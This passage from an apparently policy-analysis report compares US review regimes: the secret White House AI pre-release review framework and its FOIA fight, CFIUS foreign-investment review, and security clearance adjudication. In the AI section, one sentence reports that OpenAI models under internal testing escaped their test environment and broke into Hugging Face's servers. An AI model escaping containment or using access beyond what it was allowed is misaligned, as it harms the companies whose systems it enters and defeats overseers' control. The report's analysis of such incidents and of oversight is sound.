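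The two sides agreed in September to narrow the request. The government answered on 30 October in a letter that Protect Democracy posted. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the four agencies found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page. The letter came with a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and gives the legal ground for withholding it.

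| Withheld records | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI laboratories which trusted partners had clearance | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects classified national-security information. Exemption 3 protects information that another statute keeps secret, and the government cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 as that statute. Exemption 4 protects confidential business information, and Exemption 5 protects internal deliberations, legal advice and presidential communications.

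The government's claims for withholding the trusted partners' names are the most persuasive. It says it took the names from confidential customer lists that developers submitted, and a company has a legitimate interest in keeping its customers' names from its rivals. If the names were published, foreign spies would also know which organisations had early access to a powerful hacking tool, and so where to look for it.

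The claims over the framework are harder to accept. Exemption 1 applies only to properly classified information, yet in August an official had implied that the framework was unclassified. The official may have spoken loosely, or officials may have classified the document later. If only some passages are classified, the agencies should have released the rest, but they said they could not reasonably separate any of it. The letter says disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", but officials had already sent a draft to companies for corrections.

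Exemption 5 has a similar problem, because a finished policy is no longer under deliberation. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed a separate request for the framework, told the Daily Signal that final agency decisions like this were "textbook public records". Presidential communications can stay secret even when they are final, so the government may have a better argument there, though that argument is weaker for a document that officials showed to Meta and Microsoft.

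The only record the agencies offered on legal authority is the draft executive order, which dates from three days after the cancelled signing and includes a discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The public therefore still doesn't know which statute, if any, the government relies on. The government may not need a statute to invite cooperation, but it would need one to impose a binding rule.

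The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* says the refusal came "despite" the September agreement. The refusal didn't necessarily breach that agreement, because agreeing on what to search for doesn't normally oblige an agency to release what it finds. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by 6 November, but the suit has still put some reasons on record. The public knows the framework's title, length and date from the index, and a judge can use it to test each ground for withholding the framework.

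### Whether the framework amounts to licensing

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told Fortune that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) also describes the scheme as licensing in practice. Lawyers writing on Mondaq are more cautious. They say participation "may prove closer to de facto mandatory" because a developer that stays out risks scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

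On paper, the government has a good case that the order does not create a licensing system. The order neither forbids developers to release models without permission nor punishes those who do, and the framework exempts open models altogether. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the order. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that it "gets the balance right".

Critics reply that developers are compelled by other means. The Commerce Department had shown with its order against Anthropic that it could take a model off the market, and developers that received the request over GPT-5.6 or the invitation to join the framework would have known this. Someone familiar with the discussions told Axios that the scheme relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

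Tillipman describes a slower way the review could become compulsory, through government purchasing. An agency could give bidders extra credit for having put their models through the review, and later make it a condition of bidding. FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, developed in much this way. It began as guidance from the White House budget office, became a practical requirement for selling to the government, and Congress eventually wrote it into statute. A contractor that has to meet such terms may also demand the same from its AI supplier, even if the supplier has no government contract. Tillipman made this forecast before officials had finished the framework, and a change of administration could interrupt the process.

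If a developer released a covered model without review and suffered no consequences, that would show the framework is voluntary in practice. No such case is public. Until one occurs, the framework probably effectively requires review for the few developers that build the strongest closed models and sell to the government, and is much looser for everyone else.

Developers under this framework have fewer rights than they would under a real licensing system. Before BIS refuses a chip exporter a licence, it must explain its reasons and hear the exporter's reply. The executive order gives AI developers neither right.

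### Secrecy and the largest developers

In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports their argument that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories while everyone else works without knowing what the framework contains. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which organised the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, also said that Congress needed to see the framework because it was considering its own AI legislation.

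Three large developers helped shape the text, and most of their potential competitors have never read it. A start-up close to building frontier models can't plan its security or its release schedule around requirements it hasn't seen. Stan reports that smaller and open-source companies were generally absent from the August presentation, although Forlini's sources say a variety of smaller companies attended.

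The disadvantage is smaller than it may appear for a start-up whose models are too weak for the framework to cover, because it escapes the review entirely. Developers of open models also escape it, but some told Nolan that this could hurt them because customers might prefer closed models that appear "government-approved". The order doesn't create a seal of approval, and Tillipman notes that a covered designation is closer to a warning label, but companies could still use the designation to sell their models.

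The choice of trusted partners may matter more commercially. If officials work from the developers' customer lists, a bank or hospital that isn't already a customer of a leading laboratory may have no way to become a trusted partner. Its competitors could meanwhile be repairing their systems with a tool it can't buy. It was also unclear in August whether allied governments could qualify, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

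According to the Daily Signal, the reasons given for secrecy before the lawsuit were national security and the fact that the document was still changing. The case for hiding the test questions is strong, and even Tillipman, a critic of the scheme, thinks they should stay confidential. The framework might also describe how the government stores models that would be valuable to a thief. But an agency can redact those details and release the rest. The fact that the document was still changing is a weaker reason, because agencies often publish guidance and revise it later. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the tests but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

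### The framework on the four yardsticks

The framework is somewhat more predictable than the June export order, at least for companies inside it. They can ask in advance whether a model is covered, and they know that the first stage should take no more than 30 days. Outsiders can predict very little, because nobody can calculate from public information whether a model will qualify, as an exporter can for a chip, and the order sets no deadline for allowing a general release.

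The framework looks vulnerable to lobbying. Technology leaders stopped one version of the order with phone calls, and the leading laboratories then commented privately on the framework. Officials need to consult the people who build the models, and some of the laboratories' requests may have been sensible, but no rival or independent researcher could see the proposals in time to object.

Apart from the leaks, the government has protected its secrets well. It has withheld the seven pages of procedure as well as the sensitive names, which is more than the order required. The requirements for secure storage and access logs should also protect developers' secrets, but the Congressional Research Service warned that gathering sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems would make those systems a target.

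The government has published no findings, so it is unknown whether the review makes releases safer. The review could catch a dangerous ability before the public gets a model, and even a short head start helps defenders. But companies submit a model when it is nearly finished, and some of the danger comes earlier. In July, OpenAI models undergoing internal tests escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A review that starts just before release would have come too late to prevent this. OpenAI published a 37-page report on the incident in August, and the independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation the same day. According to Axios, the government's framework contains no process for reporting such incidents to the public.

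## Foreign investment review by CFIUS

The framework for reviewing AI models is only a few months old and has almost no track record, whereas the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) dates from 1975. Its deadlines and the factors it considers are public, but it keeps almost all of its decisions secret. The Treasury chairs the committee, which is made up of nine departments and White House offices. The committee can clear a deal or attach conditions to it, but only the President can block one.

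### Which deals CFIUS can review

CFIUS gets its powers from a section of *Title 50* of the U.S. Code. It can review any takeover that could give a foreign person control of an American business, whatever the industry. Control means the power to decide important matters, even if the owner never uses it. CFIUS can also review smaller stakes in businesses that develop critical technologies, run critical infrastructure or hold sensitive personal data, if the stake brings a board seat, unpublished technical information or a say in certain decisions. It can also review purchases and leases of land at ports or near military sites.

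The definition of critical technologies relies heavily on the export control lists. It also includes emerging technologies that the government identifies under the provision of the 2018 export-control statute that Lutnick cited against Anthropic. A new export control can therefore allow CFIUS to review small foreign investments in companies that make the controlled item.

Filing is voluntary for most deals, but mandatory for some investments in critical technology and when a foreign government acquires a substantial interest in a sensitive business. Companies file voluntarily because clearance gives them a "safe harbor": neither CFIUS nor the President will reopen the deal unless the parties gave false information or broke their commitments. If companies skip the review, the government can still undo the deal years later. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Chinese company Suirui to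 sell Jupiter Systems, an American maker of display equipment that it had bought five years earlier.

Anthropic had no comparable protection when the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 off the market, although officials had reportedly approved its launch.

### From filing to decision

A company can start with a declaration, which is a short form of about five pages, or file a full notice. If it submits a draft notice and agrees that CFIUS has jurisdiction, the committee has ten business days to comment on the notice or accept it.

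| Stage | Time limit | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | 30 days | Clearance, a request for a full notice, no conclusion, or a review that CFIUS starts itself |
| Review of a notice | 45 days | Clearance or an investigation |
| Investigation | 45 days, or 60 in extraordinary circumstances | Clearance, withdrawal or referral to the President |
| President | 15 days | A public decision to allow, suspend or prohibit the deal |

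The Director of National Intelligence gives the committee a threat analysis, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)*. The committee must then assess three factors, which its website defines: the foreign buyer's intent and capability to harm US security (threat), how open the American business is to such harm (vulnerability), and what could happen if the buyer exploited that weakness (consequence).

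Suppose a state-owned foreign company wants to buy the only American maker of a radar part. The threat is that the buyer's government could tell it to stop supplying the Pentagon. The Pentagon is vulnerable because it has no other supplier, and the consequence could be grounded aircraft. A buyer from a friendly country would reduce the threat, and a second American supplier would reduce the vulnerability. Officials using this method have to say which part of the risk worries them, which helps them choose a remedy.

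CFIUS can act against a deal only if it has credible evidence of a risk and other laws don't adequately address that risk. The statute lists ten factors for the committee to consider, including domestic production for defence and the country's technological leadership. An eleventh allows any other factor that the President or the committee thinks appropriate, so a company can't use the list to rule out an objection.

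If officials find a risk they can manage, they must justify conditions in a written analysis before negotiating a mitigation agreement with the company. The terms must be likely to work, and officials must be able to verify compliance. Recent agreements have required companies to separate their computer networks from the foreign owner's, appoint a government-approved security officer, or guarantee supplies to the government for a fixed period. If no conditions would be enough, the parties can abandon the deal or let it go to the President.

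### What outsiders can see

CFIUS's jurisdiction, time limits, statutory factors and yearly statistics are public. The law keeps the case file confidential, including the fact that a company has filed, with limited exceptions. The public learns of most cases only if the companies announce them. The President has to announce a decision but doesn't have to publish the analysis behind it.

In July 2026 the committee published a risk matrix that applies the three-part test to eight kinds of risk, such as technology transfer, cybersecurity and assurance of supply. But CFIUS gives one list of sample conditions for all eight, so a company can't tell which conditions go with which risk. The committee also keeps the right, in its "sole discretion", to demand different conditions or recommend a prohibition. *CFIUS Modernization* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, notes that other recent changes, including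 consultations before filing and an internal "shot clock", leave the security standards as they were.

### The figures for 2025

In its August 2026 report on 2025, CFIUS counted 140 declarations and 207 notices. It cleared 92 of the declarations, or 66 per cent, and asked for a full notice in 36 cases. It investigated 114 of the notices.

The committee says it cleared 67 per cent of "all covered transactions" in the first period, which is 30 days for a declaration and 45 for a notice. Its own tables don't support that wording. They imply that about 90 notices cleared in the first period, and adding the 92 declarations makes 182 of 347 filings, or 52 per cent. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Releases CFIUS Annual Report for 2025* gives the same 67 per cent as a share of "distinct transactions", counting a deal once however often the parties file. That fits much better, because the law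 firm Morgan Lewis, in *More Filings, Not More Certainty* (2026), estimates the number of distinct transactions at about 274, which would make the share 66 per cent.

The difference matters because refiling is common. Parties withdrew 61 notices and refiled 51 of them, usually because CFIUS had found a risk and they wanted more time to consider CFIUS's conditions. Refiling resets the deadlines, so a case can go through two full rounds without anyone missing one. According to Clifford Chance (2026), the share of notices withdrawn and refiled rose from 18 per cent in 2023 to 25 per cent in 2025.

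Funding lapses also stopped the clock for more than 120 days in total. The government-wide shutdown in autumn 2025 accounted for 43 of them, and another 80 fell in early 2026, 76 of them because parts of one member, the Department of Homeland Security, had no budget. A 45-day review that began just before the Homeland Security lapse would have taken about four months. Stopping the clock is safer than the practice in export licensing, which treats a late department as having no objection, but it means that the government's budget disputes delay the applicant.

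Outright refusals are rare. In 2025, parties abandoned seven deals because CFIUS could not identify adequate conditions or because the parties rejected the conditions it proposed. They abandoned three more for commercial reasons, and the President prohibited two. Over ten years, 2,263 notices led to nine presidential decisions. The committee therefore exercises most of its power in confidential negotiations, where a company that wants to close its deal has good reason to accept conditions it considers unnecessary.

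CFIUS cleared deals under 15 new mitigation agreements in 2025 and was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions at the end of the year. The law firm Wiley's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) adds that monitoring agencies made 40 site visits, down from 79 in 2024, and that the committee disclosed no fines, although some visits found violations. The violations may have been minor, but agreements protect security only if somebody enforces them, and the shutdown left fewer people to do so.

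### Ralls and the right to see the evidence

The main court ruling on CFIUS concerns four small wind-farm companies in Oregon with sites near a Navy training range. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought them in 2012 and notified CFIUS only afterwards. The committee ordered construction to stop, and President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell. Neither the committee nor the president gave Ralls the evidence or detailed reasons.

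The statute bars courts from reviewing the President's decision. But in 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington held that it could examine how he had reached it, as the law firm Crowell's *Appeals Court Finds Foreign Investor Due More Process Than CFIUS Provided* (2014) explains. Ralls already owned the wind-farm companies, so the Constitution did not let the government take that property without due process. The court held that the government had to give Ralls notice of the official action, the unclassified evidence behind it and a chance to rebut that evidence, as Wiley's *Landmark CFIUS Ruling in Ralls Case* (2014) explains. The government could keep the classified evidence secret.

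The appeals court sent the case back to a lower court so that Ralls could get this process, according to Justia's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments, et al* (2014). It did not say that the sale order was wrong. The ruling gave Ralls a chance to answer the unclassified part of the case against it, and perhaps a better bargaining position. The two sides settled in 2015 without publishing the full terms, and Ralls did not keep the wind farms.

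Later investors may have gained more than Ralls, since officials must now prepare an unclassified account that a company can challenge. The ruling left some doubt about when they must provide it. JD Supra's *Shedding Light on CFIUS* points out that the duty could arise during the committee's review, during its investigation or only once the case reaches the President. The reasoning also depends on property the company already holds, so a buyer that waits for clearance may have a weaker claim than one that closes first, which is an awkward incentive in a system that relies on voluntary filing.

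### Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel

In December 2023 the Japanese company Nippon Steel agreed to buy US Steel for $14.9 billion, including debt. The United Steelworkers union, which had backed a lower offer from an American rival, Cleveland-Cliffs, opposed the deal and said Nippon had not consulted it. US Steel is based in Pennsylvania, one of the most closely contested states in the 2024 presidential election.

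Both main candidates took a position long before CFIUS finished its review. Trump said in January 2024 that he would block the deal "instantaneously". In March President Biden said US Steel should stay in American ownership, and the union endorsed him six days later. Some local union members supported the sale because Nippon promised to invest in their ageing mills. Nippon hired former secretary of state Mike Pompeo to help make its case, and offered workers a $5,000 bonus each if the deal closed.

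The committee wrote to the companies on 31 August. According to press accounts of the letter, the committee was concerned that Nippon might cut American steel production or discourage US Steel from seeking tariffs on imports. The companies replied within days, in about 100 pages. CFIUS then let them withdraw and refile, which moved the decision past the election. In December it told Biden that its members couldn't agree, and on 3 January 2025 he prohibited the deal. He stated in the order that there was "credible evidence" of a threat to national security but did not describe any.

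The security argument about steel is reasonable. The statute directs CFIUS to consider whether domestic industry can meet defence needs, and a foreign owner may prefer to protect mills in its own country when demand falls. But Japan is a close ally, and Defense Secretary Jim Mattis wrote in 2018 that military needs took only about 3 per cent of American steel output. Conditions could also address the risk, and a few days before the prohibition Nippon had offered the US government a veto over cuts in production capacity.

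Biden's early statement suggests that politics influenced the outcome, and the companies argued in court that he had prejudged the case to win the union's support. But he issued the order two months after the election, when he had no votes left to gain. He may have been keeping a promise, or he may have believed that a large steelmaker should be American.

Trump ordered a fresh review in April 2025 and allowed the purchase in June. Nippon paid the originally agreed price and got full ownership. In return it promised $11 billion of investment by 2028 and a majority of American directors, and gave the government a "golden share" that lets the President veto decisions such as closing plants or moving production abroad. The companies dropped their suit, so no court ruled on whether Biden had prejudged the matter.

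The published record explains very little of this. CFIUS devotes one sentence of its report to what is evidently this case. Without naming the companies, it says it adopted a mitigation agreement after a new review of a deal that a President had prohibited in 2025. Outsiders can't tell whether CFIUS found a smaller risk in the second review or the same risk and better conditions for managing it. The golden share goes further than the veto Nippon had offered Biden, but it addresses the same worry about production. Some of the other terms, such as keeping the headquarters in Pittsburgh, look more like industrial policy than protection against a security threat.

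The Ralls rule did little to help the companies here. They received a description of the concerns and had a chance to reply, but that chance was less useful because the person who would decide had already announced a view.

### Research on politics and investment

Researchers can't test CFIUS for favouritism the way Fotak and colleagues tested the tariff exemptions, because they have no list of the companies that filed and usually can't learn what conditions a company accepted. They have instead studied things they can observe.

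The political scientist Dustin Tingley and colleagues studied Chinese attempts to buy American companies between 1999 and 2014 to see what made political opposition in the United States more likely. Opposition was more common in security-sensitive industries, but also in economically distressed ones and in those where China restricted American buyers. This suggests that opposition is partly motivated by protecting jobs and retaliating against China's restrictions. It doesn't show that these motives change CFIUS's decisions, because politicians may object to a deal that the committee clears.

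David Godsell and colleagues compared industries that were more and less exposed to CFIUS before and after Congress strengthened the review in 2007, and found that foreign takeovers fell in the more exposed industries. Comparing industries helps to separate the law's effect from that of the financial crisis that followed. But the study can't show whether the lost takeovers were dangerous deals that the law was meant to deter or harmless ones whose buyers disliked the delay.

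A country's notice total can overstate its number of deals, because the same deal can be filed more than once. Chinese investors filed the most notices in 2025, with 33, but investors from Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada led in distinct transactions, so Chinese buyers were probably refiling more often. Officials may have been harder on them, or their deals may have carried more risk. Morgan Lewis found no significant link between case outcomes in 2025 and Trump's policy of welcoming investment from allies, but that finding covers only one year.

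None of this research shows whether lobbying helps companies win clearance. Congress is best placed to find out, because it receives a classified version of the annual report and can ask for a briefing when CFIUS recommends that the President block a deal.

### The Known Investor Program

CFIUS has begun to write more specific tests, but so far only for deciding who may use a faster procedure. Under its planned Known Investor Program, frequent foreign investors would supply detailed information about themselves in advance, so that officials wouldn't have to start afresh with each deal. The Treasury announced the idea in May 2025 and tested it confidentially with a group of frequent filers. In February 2026 it published 15 draft eligibility criteria for public comment in its *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). An official expected the programme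 to start in 2027 (Fitzgerald, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*, 2026).

The main criteria set out reasons for excluding an investor. "Adversary countries" are those on a presidential list that includes China, Russia and Iran.

| Subject | What would exclude an investor |
|---|---|
| Experience | Fewer than three separate deals filed in the past three years |
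| Plans | No new filing expected within 12 months |
| Conduct | Written notice from CFIUS, in the past five years, of a material false statement or breach of an agreement |
| Ownership | More than 10 per cent held by an adversary government or a blacklisted party, or more than 25 per cent by another party from an adversary country |
| Leadership | Any director or officer who is a national of an adversary country or mainly based there |
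| Operations | More than half of employees, all factories or all research sites in adversary countries |
| Supplies | Any known use of components or equipment from companies on certain US blacklists |

An investor can check most of these criteria against its own records. It would have to do so, because CFIUS doesn't plan to advise individual applicants on whether they qualify. In Kaplow's terms, the criteria are rules, whereas the committee applies standards in the rest of its work. They also have the usual faults of rules. A fund that owned a single drone from a blacklisted Chinese manufacturer would not qualify. A company with nine of its ten factories in China could still qualify if most of its employees worked elsewhere. An investor would be excluded if one of its directors had a Chinese passport, even if that director had lived in London for 30 years.

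With precise ownership limits, a hostile government also knows what to avoid. Swift and Soh (2026), in *Strengthening Transparency, Eligibility, and Jurisdictional Scope in Foreign Investment Reviews*, warn that layers of ownership can hide state influence. CSIS's *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS* gives the example of a German drug company that wanted to buy another German company with American operations. CFIUS flagged the deal because the buyer belonged to a Chinese investment firm. The draft criteria partly address this problem with questions about indirect holdings and parent companies, and the questionnaire that follows asks for every owner above 5 per cent.

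The experience requirement favours large investors. A sovereign wealth fund that files every few months could qualify, but a pension fund making its first American investment couldn't, however safe it was. The requirement has a practical basis, because collecting information in advance saves time only if the investor files again. But the established investors also saw the questionnaire first and gave CFIUS confidential suggestions, and Stigler's theory gives reason to watch that kind of early access.

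Meeting the criteria wouldn't guarantee clearance or even exempt an investor from filing. The law firm HSF Kramer notes in *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) that the questionnaire requires more information than an ordinary filing, and Sidley doubts in *US Treasury Publishes Its Proposal for a Fast-Track CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) whether the benefits will justify the work. The programme would make it easier to predict who gets the faster procedure, but not what CFIUS will decide about a deal.

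Even so, the Treasury published these criteria in draft and planned to make the comments public. It also helped write the AI framework, which it has refused to release. The Known Investor Program deals with foreign adversaries and sensitive technology too, so those subjects alone can't explain why the AI procedure has to stay secret.

### CFIUS on the four yardsticks

CFIUS approved more than 90 per cent of the deals it reviewed over the past five years, according to the Treasury Department, so most applicants can predict the result fairly well. Sensitive deals are much less predictable, because a company can't look up how the committee treated similar ones. The published time limits are also a poor guide to how long a company will wait, because refiling and lapses in government funding can prolong the process.

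The committee has nine members, so an investor can't easily capture it by winning over one department. The President is the weak point, as with chip licences. Nippon Steel's experience suggests that a large and politically prominent deal can be decided by bargaining with the White House. The golden share also leaves the company dependent on the President's goodwill after closing, even though the review is meant to settle the security question for good.

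Companies give CFIUS ownership records and technical details that a rival would value, and the committee protects them well. Leaks are uncommon outside the most political cases. The committee could still publish more without harm, such as anonymised summaries of the risks it found and the conditions it imposed. In its February request, the Treasury said it was considering how to tell the public more about the kinds of risk that arise, and the July matrix was a cautious first step.

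Nobody sees what the buyers in abandoned deals would have done, so the danger the review prevents is hard to judge. Companies can also fail to file. In 2025, CFIUS reviewed thousands of unreported deals, opened 62 inquiries and requested nine filings. The order against Suirui came five years after the purchase. A late order can return a company to American ownership, but it can't recover technical knowledge that the buyer has already taken abroad.

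## Security clearance decisions

CFIUS and the chip-licensing system keep individual decisions confidential, but the US Defense Department posts many of its security clearance decisions online, with reasons. A security clearance is an official finding that the government can trust a person with classified information. The criteria are public and fairly detailed, and a defence contractor's employee who fails to meet them can argue the case before an administrative judge. However, the courts have not settled whether they can protect anyone when a President ignores the process, as Donald Trump did in March 2025.

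### The thirteen guidelines

Under a 1995 executive order, agencies may generally clear only US citizens whose history "affirmatively indicates" loyalty, honesty, sound judgment and similar qualities, according to Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion in *Lee v. Garland* (2024). In Kaplow's terms, this test is a vague standard. The Director of National Intelligence made it more specific in a 2017 directive with 13 guidelines for all federal agencies. Each guideline lists conditions that raise a security concern and others that may mitigate it. The table gives one example of each.

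| Guideline | A condition that raises concern | A condition that may mitigate it |
|---|---|---|
| A. Allegiance to the United States | Association with people who plan sabotage | The person did not know their aims and cut ties on learning of them |
| B. Foreign influence | Relatives abroad who could expose the person to pressure | Contact is casual and infrequent |
| C. Foreign preference | Failing to use a US passport when entering the country | Dual citizenship comes only from birth or parents |
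| D. Sexual behaviour | Conduct that exposes the person to blackmail | The conduct can no longer serve as a basis for blackmail |
| E. Personal conduct | Deliberately leaving facts out of the security questionnaire | The person promptly corrected the omission before anyone raised it |
| F. Financial considerations | Inability to pay debts | Job loss or illness caused the debts, and the person acted responsibly |
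| G. Alcohol consumption | Drunk driving | Treatment and a lasting change in drinking habits |
| H. Drug involvement | Illegal drug use | The use was long ago and is unlikely to recur |
| I. Psychological conditions | Failing to follow a prescribed treatment plan | Treatment controls the condition and the person keeps to it |
| J. Criminal conduct | A pattern of minor offences | Evidence of rehabilitation |
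| K. Handling protected information | Disclosing it without authority | Poor training or unclear instructions caused the lapse |
| L. Outside activities | Working for a foreign government | The person stopped when told of the conflict |
| M. Use of information technology | Entering a computer system without permission | The act was unintentional and the person reported it promptly |

Officials must judge the "whole person" rather than add up points from these lists. This includes how serious and recent the conduct was, how old the person was at the time, why they did it and whether they are likely to do it again. Two people with the same debt can therefore get different decisions if one lost a job and set up a repayment plan while the other gambled. This supports Reiss's point that rules still leave officials with choices, although here the applicant at least knows what officials will consider.

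The 1995 order also requires that "any doubt" be "resolved in favor of the national security". A clearance applicant therefore does not get the benefit of the doubt that a criminal defendant gets. The reasoning is that clearing a spy could get people killed, while wrongly refusing someone deprives the government of one employee.

This rule can give weak evidence a lot of force. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency has 10,000 cleared employees, of whom 10 are spies, and gives them all a test that catches 80 per cent of spies and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest people. The test flags 8 spies and about 500 honest employees. Failing it raises the chance that someone is a spy from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 64, and many officials would call that a doubt, even though the person is still more than 98 per cent likely to be honest. If the agency dismissed everyone who failed, it would lose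 over 60 honest employees for each spy it removed. It needs a further inquiry to tell the spies from the honest employees, and those who failed need a chance to take part in it.

### From statement of reasons to published decision

Employees of defence contractors have the fullest rights. These stem from the case of William Greene, an aeronautical engineer who lost his clearance and then his job in the 1950s because of statements by people he had no chance to question. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court held that neither Congress nor the President had authorised a procedure that denied him that chance. President Eisenhower responded in 1960 with Executive Order 10865. As the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained in *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), the order bars the government from finally refusing or revoking a contractor employee's access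 without a written statement of reasons, a chance to respond and appear in person, and an opportunity to cross-examine hostile witnesses.

The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *Industrial Security Program* covers contractors' employees who do classified work for any part of the Defense Department. A case might involve an engineer at a missile company who failed to file tax returns for three years and owes $42,000.

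1. The government sends a statement of reasons. It names Guideline F and lists the unfiled returns and the debt as separate allegations.
2. The engineer has 20 days to admit or deny each allegation under oath. An applicant who doesn't want a hearing can ask for a decision on the papers.
3. At the hearing, a government lawyer has to prove any facts that the engineer disputes. The engineer has to persuade the administrative judge that the concern no longer matters, and may bring a lawyer, witnesses and documents.
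4. The judge writes a decision that sets out the facts, applies the guideline and rules for or against the engineer on each allegation, followed by an overall result.
5. Either side has 15 days to appeal. The three-member Appeal Board looks for legal errors, unsupported findings and arbitrary reasoning, but doesn't take new evidence.
6. The office removes the engineer's name and posts the decision online.

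If the engineer's tax trouble began with a divorce and a year of unemployment, the judge may treat the cause as largely outside the engineer's control. But the engineer must also have acted responsibly. Starting a repayment plan a year before the statement of reasons is good evidence of that, but starting one a week after it could be an attempt to save the clearance. An engineer who loses can learn from the written decision which part of the argument failed and what to fix before applying again.

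The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals lists its hearing decisions and Appeal Board decisions by year. An engineer with tax debts can look up how judges treated other people with tax debts, but a chip exporter or foreign investor can't look up past licence or takeover decisions in the same way. One judge's decision doesn't bind another, so the outcome may still depend on who hears the case. Because the decisions identify the judges, outsiders can look for differences between them. These comparisons could mislead, since judges may get different kinds of cases and the archive leaves out people who give up before a decision.

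### Applicants with fewer rights

The government's own staff get fewer procedural protections. Military personnel and civilian employees generally get written reasons, a chance to reply and an appeal, but not a trial-like hearing with cross-examination. Intelligence agencies also promise applicants for access to their most sensitive material notice, the right to a lawyer at their own expense, a chance to reply and an appeal. Both executive orders let an agency's head omit part of the procedure by personally certifying that it would harm national security. The exception is wide but public, and a senior official must take responsibility for using it.

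Jason Lee's case shows what an employee who gets no hearing can receive. Lee, an American of Chinese ancestry, joined the FBI in 2003 and held a Top Secret clearance. The following account is from his lawsuit, which ended before any court tested the facts.

| Stage | What happened |
|---|---|
| Concern | In a 2013 polygraph test, the examiner noted problems with Lee's answers on terrorism, releasing information without permission and hiding security violations |
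| Further evidence | In 2014 a second examiner thought Lee's breathing indicated deception |
| First decision | The FBI revoked the clearance |
| Appeal | A Justice Department committee ordered a third test in 2018. Lee first admitted that he had been a source for articles criticising the FBI's polygraph practices, then refused to answer more questions about what he had told journalists |
| Final decision | The committee upheld the revocation, and the FBI dismissed him |

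The committee's memorandum cited deception in the third polygraph test, possible deception or evasion in the earlier ones, Lee's refusal to answer, and the duty to resolve doubts in favour of national security. These reasons were much more specific than those in Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, so Lee could at least see what he had to rebut. But most of the evidence was polygraph results, which are hard to rebut, and he thought the examiners had discriminated against him because of his race and his contacts with the press.

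### Egan, Lee and the limits of court review

The courts did not decide whether Lee was right about the discrimination, mainly because of the Supreme Court's decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan lost his job at a naval facility after the Navy refused him a clearance because of his criminal record. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews dismissals of federal employees. The Court held that the Board could not review the merits of the Navy's clearance decision. It reasoned that the Constitution gives the President control over access to military secrets, that a clearance decision predicts how someone will behave, and that outsiders without security expertise cannot judge how much risk is acceptable.

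The ruling was narrower than is often assumed. The Board could still check whether the Navy had refused the clearance, whether the job required one, and whether Egan had received the procedure he was due. The government agreed at the time, accepting in its Supreme Court brief that the Board could reject a decision if the agency had failed to give notice, a statement of reasons or a chance to respond.

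In *Lee v. Garland*, the federal appeals court in Washington extended *Egan* to constitutional claims. Lee said the revocation of his clearance violated his free-speech and due-process rights and the law against job discrimination. Judge Katsas called the constitutional issue "difficult" because the Supreme Court had warned, in a case soon after *Egan*, that denying someone any court in which to bring a constitutional claim would raise a serious constitutional question. He answered that the later case concerned a statute on CIA dismissals, whereas clearances involve the President's own constitutional power. He concluded that Lee's claims raised a political question, meaning one the Constitution leaves to the elected branches.

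The decision leaves open whether Congress could limit the President's discretion, since the court considered only a situation in which Congress had not done so. Other courts have reached similar results through different reasoning. In *Shiba v. Mullin* (2026), the federal appeals court in Chicago, in an opinion by Judge Diane Sykes, rejected the claim of a man who blamed retaliation for his stalled clearance. Bloomberg Law reports that the court treated *Egan* as a limit on what judges may review, not on their power to hear the case.

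These rulings also make bias hard to study. In an ordinary discrimination case, the employer must hand over records and explain why it treated similar people differently. Lee's case ended before that stage, so nobody outside the government learned whether FBI polygraph examiners failed employees of Chinese ancestry more often than other employees.

### The revocations of March 2025

On 22 March 2025, President Trump signed a memorandum declaring that it was "no longer in the national interest" for certain people to have access to classified information. It ordered every agency to revoke their clearances. The list included Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton and "any other member" of Biden's family, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026). The memorandum cited none of the 13 guidelines and did not mention national security.

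Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents intelligence whistleblowers, was also on the list. *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney* (Cappelletti, 2025) reports that the memorandum targeted 14 others. Zaid had held a clearance for more than 20 years. In 2019 he represented the official whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment, and Trump called him a "sleazeball" at a rally. In February 2025 Zaid sued the government on behalf of FBI employees who had investigated the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol. Four days later, a news report revealed that Trump planned to revoke his clearance.

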